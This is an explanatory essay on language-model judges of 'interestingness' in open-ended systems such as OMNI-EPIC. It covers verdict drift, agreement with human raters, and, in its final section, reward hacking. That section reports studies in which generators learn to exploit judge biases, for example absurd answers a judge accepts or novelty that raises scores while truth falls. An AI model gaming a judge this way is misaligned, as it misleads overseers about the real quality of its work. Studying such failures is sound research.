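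Intelligent Go-Explore, another system from Clune's laboratory, avoids the problem because its tasks come with an outside score. The system, which Science News covered alongside OMNI-EPIC, uses GPT-4 to choose promising points in a game to return to and to decide which new situations are "interestingly new" enough to save. In a coin-collecting game, it won 22 of 25 rounds, and the four comparison methods won none. The game's rules determined who won, so the system would have lost if GPT-4 had saved the wrong situations. OMNI-EPIC has no such rules because its purpose is to invent new games.

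Faldor and colleagues conclude from the steady rise of ANNECS-OMNI that the system kept creating meaningfully new and interesting tasks for as long as they could afford to run it. That limit matters because the runs with training covered only about two dozen tasks each. Human ratings of how interesting the tasks were would have made the claim about interest much stronger, and the participants who judged success could have provided them.

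### What people still decided

Faldor and colleagues made several decisions themselves, and these limited what the models could produce. They chose PyBullet as the physics simulator, DreamerV3 as the learning algorithm, and a robot modelled on R2D2 from *Star Wars* that can take six actions: go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right, jump, or do nothing. They also trained a four-legged robot on some generated tasks to show that the method doesn't depend on one body. They wrote the three starting tasks and five worked examples of code, decided how many past tasks each prompt would contain, picked the models, and chose settings that make the replies as repeatable as possible.

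The researchers also wrote the prompts, which ban mazes and lifting things and give being fun to watch as a reason to learn a task. They chose fun as a criterion and left the model to judge which tasks meet it.

It is still unclear how much the starting tasks matter. Faldor and colleagues suggest that the choice of starting tasks has little influence, because their five shorter runs began with the same three tasks and went in quite different directions. But since the starting tasks never varied, these runs can't show whether different ones would have led somewhere else.

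Jakob Foerster objected that the system is not truly open-ended because the models did not change during a run. Clune replied, in effect, that the archive does change. He told Science News that a growing library of stepping stones might eventually carry such a system away from "its human origins" and towards ideas not rooted in human thinking. This is possible in principle, because the same model can give new answers when its prompt contains new discoveries. The published tasks do not yet show this happening. Football, dodgeball and waiting tables are familiar human activities, and 200 untested proposals are too few to show where a much longer run would go.

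The simulator may be the first of these limits to disappear. Faldor and colleagues aim for what Clune has called Darwin Completeness, the ability to generate any possible learning environment. They say that OMNI-EPIC falls short mainly because it works inside one simulator. They propose letting the system write any code, including code to download and modify existing simulators or to create a new one. Python can express any computation, so in principle the tasks could range from mathematics problems to building a computer inside Minecraft. They add that this would require more capable models. It would also give those models control over the physical rules of each world, which no task description or verdict could change in the published experiments.

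## What can make the model's verdict on the same task change?

A judge never receives a task on its own. In OMNI-EPIC, the prompt also contains instructions, a description of the robot and up to ten older tasks. If any of these parts changes, the answer may change too, even when the new task stays the same down to the last line of its code. A short notation keeps the parts separate:

verdict = J(x; h, p, θ, ε)

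The judge J gives a verdict on a task *x*. The history *h* is what the judge sees of the past, meaning the excerpt from the archive and any record of what the agent can do. The prompt *p* is the fixed wording around it, including any sample answers. The weights *θ* are the numbers that the model acquired in training and that determine how it responds to a text. Chance, *ε*, enters because language models normally pick their words partly at random. (In OMNI's formula for learning progress, p and θ had other meanings.)

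Some of these changes are much easier to notice and reverse than others.

| What changes | Part | Who or what causes it | Does it leave a trace? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The archive grows | h | The system, as agents train | Yes, in the archive | Yes, from an earlier copy |
| The program retrieves different old tasks | h | The retrieval program and its settings | Only if it logs each full prompt | Yes, by reusing the logged excerpt |
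| The model happens to answer differently | ε | Nobody | Only if someone asks twice | Partly, by asking many times |
| Someone rewords or reorders the prompt | p | Developers | Yes, if they keep old versions | Yes |
| The system rewrites its own prompt | p | The system | Only if it saves each version | Only if it saved the old one |
| A new model replaces the old one | θ | Developers, or a provider that withdraws the old one | Yes, in the model's name | Only while the old one is available |
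| A provider updates a model under the same name | θ | The provider | Not in the developers' files | Usually not |
| Developers retrain the judge | θ | Developers | Yes, if they save the weights | Yes, by reloading the old weights |

Undoing a change restores the old judge, but it doesn't return the search to its earlier state. Agents have already trained on tasks that the changed judge accepted, and those tasks have shaped later proposals.

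### One bridge, two archives

Suppose the judge is rating the task "cross a bridge with moving segments", and the archive holds only tasks on flat ground, such as running to a line or pushing a box. The program puts the ten most similar archived tasks into the judge's prompt. In all ten, the ground stays still and the robot has nowhere to fall, so the judge answers "interesting". Later in the run, the archive contains twenty bridge tasks, with gaps, slopes and segments that slide or rise. The program now puts ten of those into the same prompt template, and the same model answers "boring".

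If we ignore chance, J(x; h₁, p, θ) is "interesting" and J(x; h₂, p, θ) is "boring". The system should behave this way, since a robot that has crossed twenty bridges has less to gain from crossing another. Zhang and colleagues wrote this dependence into the sample answers in OMNI's prompt for BabyAI, the grid of rooms. One sample marks "go to some object, then open some door, then open some door" as boring because the agent can already go to an object and open a door. Another marks the same task as interesting for an agent that can move objects but has no record of opening doors.

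The judge is still shown only ten of the twenty bridges, so the archive's growth affects a verdict only by changing which ten tasks are nearest. A hundred new ball games would not change the excerpt for the bridge task, but a single new bridge could replace an old one. Which tasks count as nearest also depends on the embedding model, a separate OpenAI product with its own weights. If the developers replaced it, the program might retrieve ten bridges that don't move, and moving segments would look new again even though the archive, the prompt and the judge had not changed.

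With OMNI-EPIC's actual prompt, the model might not answer "boring" even when it compares the task with the twenty bridges. A task needs to meet only one of the prompt's five criteria, and a bridge doesn't become less fun to watch or less useful to people as the archive fills up. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe most fully, a task with this same name passed the judge even though one of the three starting tasks was already a bridge with gaps.

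### Asking the same question again

A language model writes its reply piece by piece, picking each piece from a range of likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely one. At 0 it should always pick the most likely one, and at 1 its picks vary a good deal. Faldor and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for every model in OMNI-EPIC.

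Neither OMNI paper reports how often its judge would repeat a verdict. The measurements below come from models judging other things, such as the quality of an answer or the likability of a person. They show how model judges can behave, but not how often a verdict on interestingness would change.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which of two answers to a question was better. Each model made each of 29 comparisons 50 times at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the replies went against the same model's majority. The median across comparisons was lower, at 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but on 8 of the 29 each model went against its own majority more than a fifth of the time. Yagubyan had paired answers of similar quality. Although the models picked winners in these comparisons, the paired answers differed by only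 0.19 points on average for one model and 0.36 for the other when scored separately on a ten-point scale.

In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) found far more stability. They had 34 models rate how likable 12 fictional students seemed, in three runs at a temperature of 0.7. They measured repeatability with an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when a model repeats its scores exactly. The average across models was 0.965, and 28 of the 34 reached at least 0.95.

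Differences in study design can reconcile these results. Mahmud and colleagues wrote profiles at three levels, from attractive to unattractive, and averaged five answers into each score. The wide gaps between profiles and the averaging both make ratings look stable. Yagubyan's judges had to choose between near-equals, so a small variation in judgment was enough to reverse the choice. A judge of interestingness probably faces both clear and close cases. "Collect 7 wood" is an easy case when the agent can already collect six, but a bridge whose segments move in a slightly new way is a close call, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close it was.

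Lowering the temperature makes verdicts more repeatable in some systems. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at 1. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025) compared scores for 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to code changes. Open models that the researchers ran themselves became less stable as the temperature rose, but GPT-4, which they could use only through its provider's interface, varied about equally at every setting. Yagubyan also found some reversals at 0 and suggests that they come from how providers run their models, for example by processing many requests together. OMNI-EPIC's judge is also a hosted model, so a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee that it would repeat its verdicts.

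Verdicts can also be less consistent when the comparison is hard, and in one study difficulty mattered far more than temperature. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable two Qwen3 models were when choosing between two answers. The smaller model's instability score was about 0.13 on easy items and 0.38 on hard ones, and it barely changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9. The larger model was slightly less stable on both.

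Developers can ask the model the same question many times and take the majority answer. In Yagubyan's data, 11 replies were enough on average to match the majority of 50 with 95% probability. Majorities are less reliable on close calls. If a judge would label a task interesting 60% of the time, the majority of 11 independent replies will still be "boring" about one time in four. OMNI-EPIC asks only once, and OMNI's stored answers make the model's first reply permanent.

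### Changing the words

The wording of the prompt can change the model's verdict. The clearest evidence comes from the Crafter setting with synonyms. GPT-3 first labelled synonyms such as "gather wood" boring for an agent that could already "collect wood", as most readers of English would. But the agent had no prior knowledge of language, so it had to learn the two phrases separately. When Zhang and colleagues added this fact to OMNI's prompt, GPT-3 labelled the synonyms interesting.

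With the original prompt, agents learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 they learned with learning progress alone. With the edited prompt, they learned 393, about as many as the 389 they learned with the experimenters' oracle. The extra tasks were all repeats. Agents learned 66 interesting tasks with either prompt, but their average success rate on interesting tasks rose from 56% to 62% with the edited one.

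That edit gave the judge new information about the agent, but rewording that adds no information can also change an outcome. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and a different structure, and tried both on ten questions, 20 times each per judge. The majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. With two judges and ten questions, that is only about five cases, and chance may account for some of them. If a judge's verdicts vary between runs, the majority can change without any rewording.

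In a larger test, reported in *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 school essays in Portuguese and 11 of them also grade 1,400 in English. The models graded a subset of the essays using a paraphrased marking guide. In Portuguese, the order of the models from strictest to most lenient stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two guides. In English the correlation was only 0.56, so a harmless-looking paraphrase could change which judge was stricter.

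The order of items may also matter, but the evidence is weaker. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first of two answers in 21 of 29 comparisons, while GPT-4.1-mini did so in 17, which chance could explain. The experiment also shuffled the order between trials, so it is unclear whether those majorities reflect position or a real preference for one set of answers. OMNI-EPIC's judge assesses one new task at a time, so only the ten old tasks it is given have an order. OMNI puts many tasks in one prompt. If GPT-3 skips some, the program prompts it again with only those, so two tasks in the same round can get their verdicts from different lists.

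A system could also change its own prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried something close to this by showing GPT-3 and GPT-4 the agent's success rates and asking for an analysis. Both analyses identified differences in the agent's success between synonymous tasks, and both models' verdicts on the synonyms then changed from boring to interesting. The researchers had made the same correction by hand. These were single demonstrations, and in OMNI's training runs people wrote the prompts. If a system added such analyses to its prompt as it ran, *p* would change without anyone deciding to change it, and a mistaken analysis could influence every later verdict.

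### Changing the model

Models differ in strictness even when they rank things alike. The 34 models that Mahmud and colleagues tested put the 12 students in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.95 between pairs of models. But the models' average scores ranged from 3.87 to 5.09 on a seven-point scale. If a program kept every student profile that scored above 4.5, the choice of model would determine whether it kept many of the profiles in the middle.

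In Sunkavalli's study, the strictest and most lenient of the 12 judges differed by 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All 12 had similar correlations with human graders, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer comparing only those correlations would have had little reason to prefer one judge over another. In OMNI-EPIC, switching to a stricter judge would cause more tasks to be discarded, even if both judges ranked the tasks in the same order.

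Models may also differ in which standards they treat as important. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to rate the importance of 26 standards that earlier research had found people use when judging creative ideas. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast treated 20 of them as important, DeepSeek V3 and ERNIE 3.5 treated 14, Claude Haiku 4.5 treated 12, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite treated 11. When the researchers grouped the responses by similarity, the best fit had six groups, each containing only one model's responses.

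Creativity is the closest of these judgments to interestingness, though the two are not the same, and OMNI-EPIC's prompt names "creative or surprising" as a ground for accepting a task. All six models gave high importance to novelty and some weight to whether an idea is enjoyable. They differed more on usefulness, which GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast included among their standards, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept mostly to novelty and enjoyment. Replacing a model that has broader standards with one that has narrower standards might therefore produce a search that still favours new and entertaining tasks but gives less weight to useful ones. OMNI-EPIC's prompt might prevent this, because it explicitly mentions usefulness. Lyu and colleagues also measured the standards the models *reported*, which may not be the ones they apply. The models with broader standards did agree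 somewhat better with human ratings of 1,103 actual ideas, which suggests that the reports carry some information about how the models judge.

Replacing a model with its successor can also shift the verdicts. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, including successive versions of Claude Sonnet. In all five, strictness changed by more than chance could explain, and the largest change was 133 points out of 1,000. The comparison cannot show whether the new weights or other changes in how the provider runs the model caused these shifts. Agreement with human graders also changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same.

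Developers don't always choose when to switch models. Between the Portuguese and English parts of Sunkavalli's study, the provider classed Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and its service stopped answering the study's requests, so there are no English results for it. Several model names in the study were also aliases, which a provider can redirect to a different version. To guard against this, Sunkavalli had the models re-score 12 fixed essays at intervals. This check caught only the withdrawal, which would have been obvious without it, so the study shows that a silent update is possible but doesn't document one. Faldor and colleagues specified dated versions of their models, such as the GPT-4o of 13 May 2024. A dated name protects a run against silent updates, but the run can be repeated later only if the provider still offers that version.

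Retraining changes *θ* on purpose. Zhang and colleagues propose using human feedback, which would mean fine-tuning the judge on people's ratings of its verdicts as often as necessary. Developers who hold the weights can keep every earlier version and rerun old prompts on it. Customers of a hosted model can do this only as long as the provider allows.

Even with the archive fixed, the verdict on the bridge task can change if the judge changes. The old judge, with weights θ₁, compares the task with the twenty other bridges in the archive and labels it boring. A newer judge, with weights θ₂, might put more value on tasks that are fun to watch and label the same task interesting.

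| | Old model (θ₁) | New model (θ₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of flat-ground tasks (h₁) | Interesting | Interesting |
| Archive of twenty bridges (h₂) | Boring | Interesting |

The verdict changes down the first column because the robot's experience has grown. It changes across the bottom row because of judge drift, a change in the judge that alters its verdicts on fixed items. Both changes can happen at once in a real run. If a system starts with the old model and a flat-ground archive and ends with the new model and twenty bridges, its log records "interesting" both times, although the old model would have rejected the task by the end. To detect the drift, someone has to give both models the same task, excerpt and prompt, which requires a saved copy of the excerpt and continued access to the old model.

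## How closely do model judgments of interestingness match people's?

Two models can judge the same bridge task differently, and nothing in the log shows which is right. Calling the newer verdict an error or a correction requires a standard outside both models. OMNI's premise suggests people's own judgments as that standard, because the model is meant to stand in for what people find interesting. The oracle comparison in Crafter tested this match only weakly, since the experimenters supplied the labels. Stronger tests come from mathematics and research ideas, where many people with no stake in OMNI have shown or said what they value.

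### What mathematicians single out

Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for the proof checker Lean, contains about 237,000 hand-written theorems. Mathematicians have drawn attention to only a small fraction of them, and Gangloff used three records of which theorems they chose. Contributors often list a file's main results at the top, which gives 3,205 theorems. Four curated lists, including a well-known list of 100 theorems, link to results in the library. The documentation also gives names to 1,684 theorems, such as Fermat's little theorem. The three records hardly overlap, and none was made to test a model.

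The main judge was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. It rated each theorem from 0 (a routine technical lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark). Gangloff hid the theorems' names so that the model could not identify a famous result by name alone. He compared the model with a formula that weighs 15 measurable features, such as the length of the statement, the ratio of proof length to statement length, and the longest chain of earlier results that the proof depends on. Gangloff fitted the weights to the mathematicians' choices and tested them on files not used in the fitting.

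The scores below are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a theorem people singled out than to one from the same field that they did not. Random scoring would get 0.5, and a perfect ranking would get 1.

| Method | Main results of a file | Curated lists | Named results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Judge, shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
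| Fitted features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features beat the judge in every column, but they used the proofs, which the judge had not seen. When Gangloff showed the judge the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, it matched the features on main results and named results and beat them on the curated lists, with no training on the mathematicians' choices. That is a respectable result, though a single number that any program can compute from the library, the length of the longest chain, achieves most of that performance on main results.

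Many of these pairs consist of an important theorem and a minor lemma. Gangloff also tried a harder comparison on 20,144 mathematics papers, asking which results the authors had chosen to state in the introduction. The judge had to rank results from the same paper, and its AUROC fell to 0.669.

The judge's advantage on curated lists seems to come from prior exposure to the canon, the results that mathematicians teach and survey. Gangloff tested how well the judge could predict, from four past dates in Mathlib's history, which unlisted theorems would later join the lists. It scored between 0.85 and 0.89, ahead of the features each time. But the later additions included results such as Roth's theorem, which were famous long before anyone added them to Mathlib, so the judge could do well without assessing anything new. It did much worse at predicting which results later papers would cite by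 number (0.591), and the original authors' emphasis predicted these citations better (0.625).

Memory doesn't fully explain the match, however. On 1,418 papers posted after the judge's release, the judge picked out the results in the introduction slightly better than on older papers, at 0.702 against 0.674. Gangloff attributes the gain to more complete source files. Judging tasks that a system has just invented is more like judging these new papers than the curated lists, because no canon exists for the tasks.

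### Near-copies and stepping stones

The judge in OMNI mostly has to tell a worthwhile task from a slight variation on it, and a ranking of a whole library is poor evidence of that ability. Gangloff therefore took 1,467 singled-out theorems and had a language model write dull variants of each: special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants. Lean filtered out variants that made no sense or merely restated the original, and an automatic prover removed those it could not prove, leaving a median of six candidates in each group.

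In 34% of groups, the judge gave its top score to the theorem that people had chosen, compared with 21% expected from a random pick. With the trivial variants removed, the figures were 45% for the judge and 26% for a random pick. The judge therefore has some ability to recognise the original theorem, but in most groups it gives its top score to a near-copy.

The formula appeared to do much better, at 62% with the trivial variants removed. Most of this advantage came from features that measure how predictable a statement is from the text before it in the file. Mathematicians write that text to lead up to the original theorem, so the original fits it better than a variant does. An explorer that has just produced six candidates has no such text. Across all groups, removing these features cut the formula's success rate from 55% to 33%, about the same as the judge's. Even then, the weights partly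 reflected how the language model builds its variants. In a stricter test, with special cases left out of the fitting, the formula picked the original over a special case in only 16% of pairs.

Several details of the experiment make the judge's 45% hard to apply to OMNI. Qwen2.5-32B both wrote the variants and judged them, and it may favour its own phrasing. No mathematician compared the variants with the originals, so people might also prefer some of the generalisations that the judge preferred. The judge scored each statement separately, whereas OMNI's judge is told what the agent can already do, which should make a repeat easier to spot. A repeat such as "Collect 7 wood" is far cruder than a weakened theorem. The experiment is probably a better guide to OMNI-EPIC, whose near-copies are bridges with slightly different moving parts.

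Mathlib's files also list their main definitions, and in Gangloff's results the judge identified these only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.549. Counting how later work used a definition did better, at 0.677, and a definition's form did not predict how much it would be used. Mathematicians seem to value theorems for their content but definitions for what they make possible, which is also why stepping stones are valuable in an open-ended search. If tasks resemble definitions in this respect, a judge that reads only a task's description and code has little information about its value.

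### One standard or several?

The comparison with people makes sense only if people agree to some extent. To measure how far the three groups of mathematicians share a standard, Gangloff fitted one common set of weights, plus a small deviation for each group, and calculated how much of a group's signal the common weights keep:

share kept = (AUROC with common weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with own weights − 0.5)

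For the main results of a file, the common weights score 0.758 and the group's own weights score 0.783. These scores are 0.258 and 0.283 above 0.5, so the common weights achieve 91% of the gain that the group's own weights do. The share is 99% for the curated lists and 98% for named results. The common weights give higher scores to theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, depend on a long chain of earlier results and draw on several fields.

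These percentages somewhat overstate the agreement, because the common weights were partly fitted to the choices of the group they then predict. Weights fitted only to named results score 0.706 at ranking a file's main results, which by the same formula keeps about 73% of the signal. The groups have a lot in common but are not interchangeable.

Weights fitted separately to each field, such as algebra or probability, predicted no better than common weights fitted to all fields together. Individual mathematicians had their own tastes, however. For each of 500 prolific authors, Gangloff split the papers into two halves and estimated the author's deviation from the common weights on each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field. Knowing an author's taste improved AUROC by only 0.008.

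The common weights also predicted a list of 100 theorems in a separate library, Metamath, almost as well as weights fitted to that library (0.769 against 0.778). They failed on Metamath's elementary named laws, such as the commutative law, ranking them below ordinary results. Presumably mathematicians name the commutative law mainly because they use it all the time, not because of its proof.

That case shows the weakness of the whole approach, which Gangloff acknowledges. People can single out a result without finding it interesting. Teachers include some theorems because they are easy to prove in class, and authors cite technical lemmas because they need them. Agreement among mathematicians may also come from a shared education. Mathematics is also an unusually convenient domain, since every theorem in Mathlib has an explicit proof and a known chain of dependencies, while a task such as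 a robot carrying plates through a restaurant has nothing comparable.

### Average opinion and the range of opinions

Asking people directly avoids having to guess why they chose something. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people with college-level mathematics experience through a crowdsourcing site. Each person rated how interesting ten competition problems were, from 0 to 100, after thinking about each for at least a minute. The ten came from a set of 18 problems, which twelve language models also rated, most of them 20 times each.

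The best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as another group of people would. The researchers squared the correlation between the people's average rating of each problem and a model's average, which gives 1 for a perfect match. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.78, while comparing two random halves of the participants gave about 0.72. However, the comparison used only 18 problems, and one of them was "What is 28 + 13?". Obvious cases like this make any two raters appear to agree more.

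The models did worse at reproducing how much people differ. Mishra and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, here the average number of points the ratings in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. The two halves of the human sample were 9.5 points apart. The models were between 12.4 and 21.9 points from the human ratings, and two of the most capable, GPT-5 and o3, were among the furthest away.

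Mistral 7B, one of the smallest models in the study, came closest to people's judgments. This may be due more to randomness in its answers than to good judgment, because lowering its temperature from 1 to 0.3 increased its distance from people's answers to 19.0 points. Pooling the answers of three Mistral models and o3 reduced the distance to about 9 points, about the distance between the two halves of the human sample. OMNI-EPIC makes a single check, so it gets only one answer to a question that people may answer in many ways.

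The models' ratings of interest also followed their ratings of difficulty much more closely than people's did. The squared correlation between the two ratings was 0.47 for a typical participant, but about 0.9 or higher for the dedicated reasoning models. If the models' figures come from averages over repeated answers, part of this gap is an artefact, because averaging removes noise that a single participant's ratings still contain. If some of the gap is real, using such a model as the judge would pull a search towards harder tasks even where people would prefer an easy but charming one. The models also differed from people in the reasons they gave. The researchers asked 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much various qualities, such as an elegant statement, add to a problem's interest. The competitors' answers covered the whole scale, while most models gave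 only one or two different answers across 50 repetitions.

Mishra and colleagues also tested problems written by language models, the kind of material that OMNI-EPIC's judge assesses. New participants found many of them engaging, with average ratings around 60, but no model predicted these ratings well. The best correlation was 0.336, which chance could explain, and the models that had matched people on human-written problems did no better than the rest. Part of the drop may come from the narrower range of problems, since all of them were meant to be interesting and none resembled 28 + 13. A judge inside an open-ended system faces the same narrow range, however, because the proposals it assesses were also generated to be interesting.

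### Research ideas

Studies of research ideas use newer models and far more people, but most collect ratings of novelty or promise rather than interestingness. The largest is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which 6,749 scientists gave 25,139 sets of ratings to hypotheses that language models had written from the scientists' own recent papers. Three models then rated the hypotheses using the same instructions. None had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true or any other measure.

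One reason was that the judges scored nearly everything somewhat above the middle of the scale. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared model and human scores for 1,381 research ideas on a five-point scale. The models mostly answered 3 or 4 and rarely called an idea "not novel". *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that scores from six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, also tended toward the middle. A judge that rarely rejects anything is a poor filter even if it ranks ideas correctly, and the second judge in OMNI-EPIC's best-described run rejected only one task.

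High agreement with people can hide this problem. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025), GPT-4o and human participants largely agreed on whether images were interesting, but both answered yes for almost every image. The study suggests that anyone asked whether something is interesting starts looking for a reason to say yes. OMNI-EPIC asks its judge much the same yes-or-no question and offers five possible reasons to say yes.

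The difficulty remains with newer models. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six models on submissions to a major machine-learning conference. They kept only the clearest cases, which were highly rated papers whose originality reviewers praised and none disputed, and poorly rated papers whose originality reviewers disputed and none praised. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the models scored between 61 and 81. When the researchers deleted the prompt's warning against trivial contributions, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from about 81 to 74, while GPT-5.4 rose from 67 to 77. Which of the two agreed better with the reviewers therefore depended on a single instruction about triviality, which OMNI's judge is meant to detect.

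Some studies report closer agreement. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), model judges agreed with two human annotators on 72% to 77% of about 60 comparisons of originality and likely impact. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) cites an earlier system whose novelty scores correlated with reviewers' scores at 0.42, about the same as the correlation between reviewers (0.41). By contrast, in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), two experts compared 50 pairs of research questions for non-obviousness. The experts agreed with each other 60% of the time, but agreement between an expert and a model fell as low as 22%. Ties probably explain some of the difference between these studies. The first study excluded ties, which removes many close calls, while in the last the models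 tended to break ties in favour of machine-written questions.

A judge can only assess what a system proposes, and models may also differ from people in what they propose. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature of four research fields up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that resembled no human paper, which suggests that these proposals were not just ahead of their time.

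People disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge could match them. Bao and colleagues examined reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that two reviewers preferred the same paper from a pair only 61% of the time. The scientists in their survey were also more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own work, even though they rated those ideas as less novel. Almost everyone would say a judge was wrong if it started to call "28 + 13" interesting. But if its verdict on one more moving bridge changes, people might well be split on that bridge too, in which case their judgments can't settle which verdict was wrong.

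## What happens when the judge is optimised against or retrained?

Most comparisons between model judges and people use items that weren't made to score well with the judge. In the OMNI paper, Zhang and colleagues predicted that if someone fine-tuned a task generator to produce tasks the judge rates as interesting, the judge might eventually stop being a good indicator of what is interesting. They based the prediction on Goodhart's law and expected it to hold for any model that becomes a target. OMNI never trains its generator this way, so its experiments don't test the prediction.

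### How training finds a judge's errors

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in the judge's scores varies from answer to answer and mostly averages out, but a consistent bias towards some feature, such as length, does not. Training rewards the generator for whatever raises the score, whether that is improving quality or exploiting the bias.

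Suppose a judge overrates tasks with many moving parts. It gives a new ball game 7 out of 10, as people would, but it gives a bridge with forty moving segments 8, when people would give it only 4. If the generator proposes such a bridge once in a hundred tasks, the judge still agrees with people almost all the time. But training makes high-scoring proposals more likely, so each batch contains more bridges than the last, until nearly every proposal is an overcomplicated bridge. By then the judge's average score has risen from about 7 to 8, while the average that people would give has fallen from about 7 to 4. Both averages changed because the generator now proposes a different mix of tasks, even though the judge stayed the same.

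A judge that agrees closely with people on ordinary proposals can still fail as an optimisation target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, separates how well a judge fits past ratings from how well it works as a target, because a good fit doesn't guarantee accuracy on the unusual outputs that optimisation produces.

Some errors are easier for training to find than others. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a generator on mathematics problems with a model judge as its only reward, while a hidden checker recorded which answers were really correct. Some judges accepted absurd answers, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". To predict which of these tricks would spread first, the researchers multiplied two rates that they could measure before training:

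exposure = how often the generator produces the trick × how often the judge accepts it

In all 12 of the main runs where a trick spread, the first trick to spread had the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate from the judge in only 6 of them. Once the first trick filled most of the answers, one with a higher acceptance rate could begin to displace it.

These results come from problems with right answers, so applying them to interestingness is an inference. If they carry over, testing the judge alone would miss part of the risk, which also depends on what the generator tends to produce. Of two related judges in the study, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) was easier to exploit. On hard problems, tricks that exploited it spread in all three runs, compared with only one run for the other judge.

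Tricks spread only on hard problems, where the generator rarely earned a reward without one, so an accepted trick stood out. An open-ended search may drift towards that situation by itself. As its archive fills up, truly new tasks become harder to find, and a proposal that only looks new earns more reward by comparison. However, the untrained generator almost never produced the tricks, so Lyu, Zhao and Qin had to plant them through fine-tuning. In control runs without planted tricks, none spread within 300 training steps.

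### Choosing proposals and training the proposer

In OMNI-EPIC, the second judge only accepts or rejects finished tasks. A filter of this kind can concentrate a flaw only so far:

flawed share of accepted tasks ≤ flawed share of proposals ÷ acceptance rate

In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe most fully, the judge accepted 22 of 23 tasks. Filtering could therefore have raised the share of tasks with any given flaw by at most about 5%, for example from 1% of the proposals to 1.05% of the accepted tasks.

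Keeping only the best of several proposals puts more optimisation pressure on the judge. If a program generates eight proposals and keeps the one with the highest score, a flaw that occurs in 1% of proposals will appear in at least one of the eight about 7.7% of the time, so even a judge that always preferred the flaw could not raise it above that share of the kept tasks. Training has no such limit, because each round starts from the generator that the previous round changed. A flaw can grow from 1% to nearly 100% if it keeps scoring higher than the alternatives.

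Repeatedly selecting outputs by a model's judgment can favour outputs that exploit that judgment, even without training. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes loops in which one model writes an answer, judges it and revises it. The answers can come to exploit the model's habits as a judge, so the scores rise while the answers serve the real goal less well. OMNI-EPIC has a weaker form of this feedback. Apart from the three starting tasks, every old task in the first model's prompt has passed the second judge, so the model builds on examples that the judge approved. But its prompt never includes a score or a rejection, and the two models come from different companies. Any such pressure is probably slight over a few dozen tasks, and nobody has tested it over thousands.

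### When the score rises and quality does not

The clearest gap between a judge's score and an outside standard comes from machine-generated hypotheses. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) checked language models' claims about machine learning against two benchmarks, HPOBench and NAS-Bench-201. Some of the claims came from a harness, the program of prompts and steps around the generating model, that an optimiser had revised to raise a judge's score. On HPOBench, 35% to 43% of these claims were true, compared with 80% to 96% of claims of the same type that the models proposed directly. On NAS-Bench-201, the share of true claims of one common type fell from 89% to 52% with Claude Opus and from 65% to 49% with Claude Sonnet, but only from 66% to 62% with GPT.

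The harness had raised the score mainly through novelty. A second judge also rated its claims as more novel but gave them lower marks for quality, so its total score hardly changed. Persuasive writing doesn't seem to explain the first judge's preference, because that judge still favoured the optimised claims in four of six comparisons after the researchers removed the sentence justifying each claim. The study covers one harness from one optimiser run, and the researchers explicitly decline to generalise from it.

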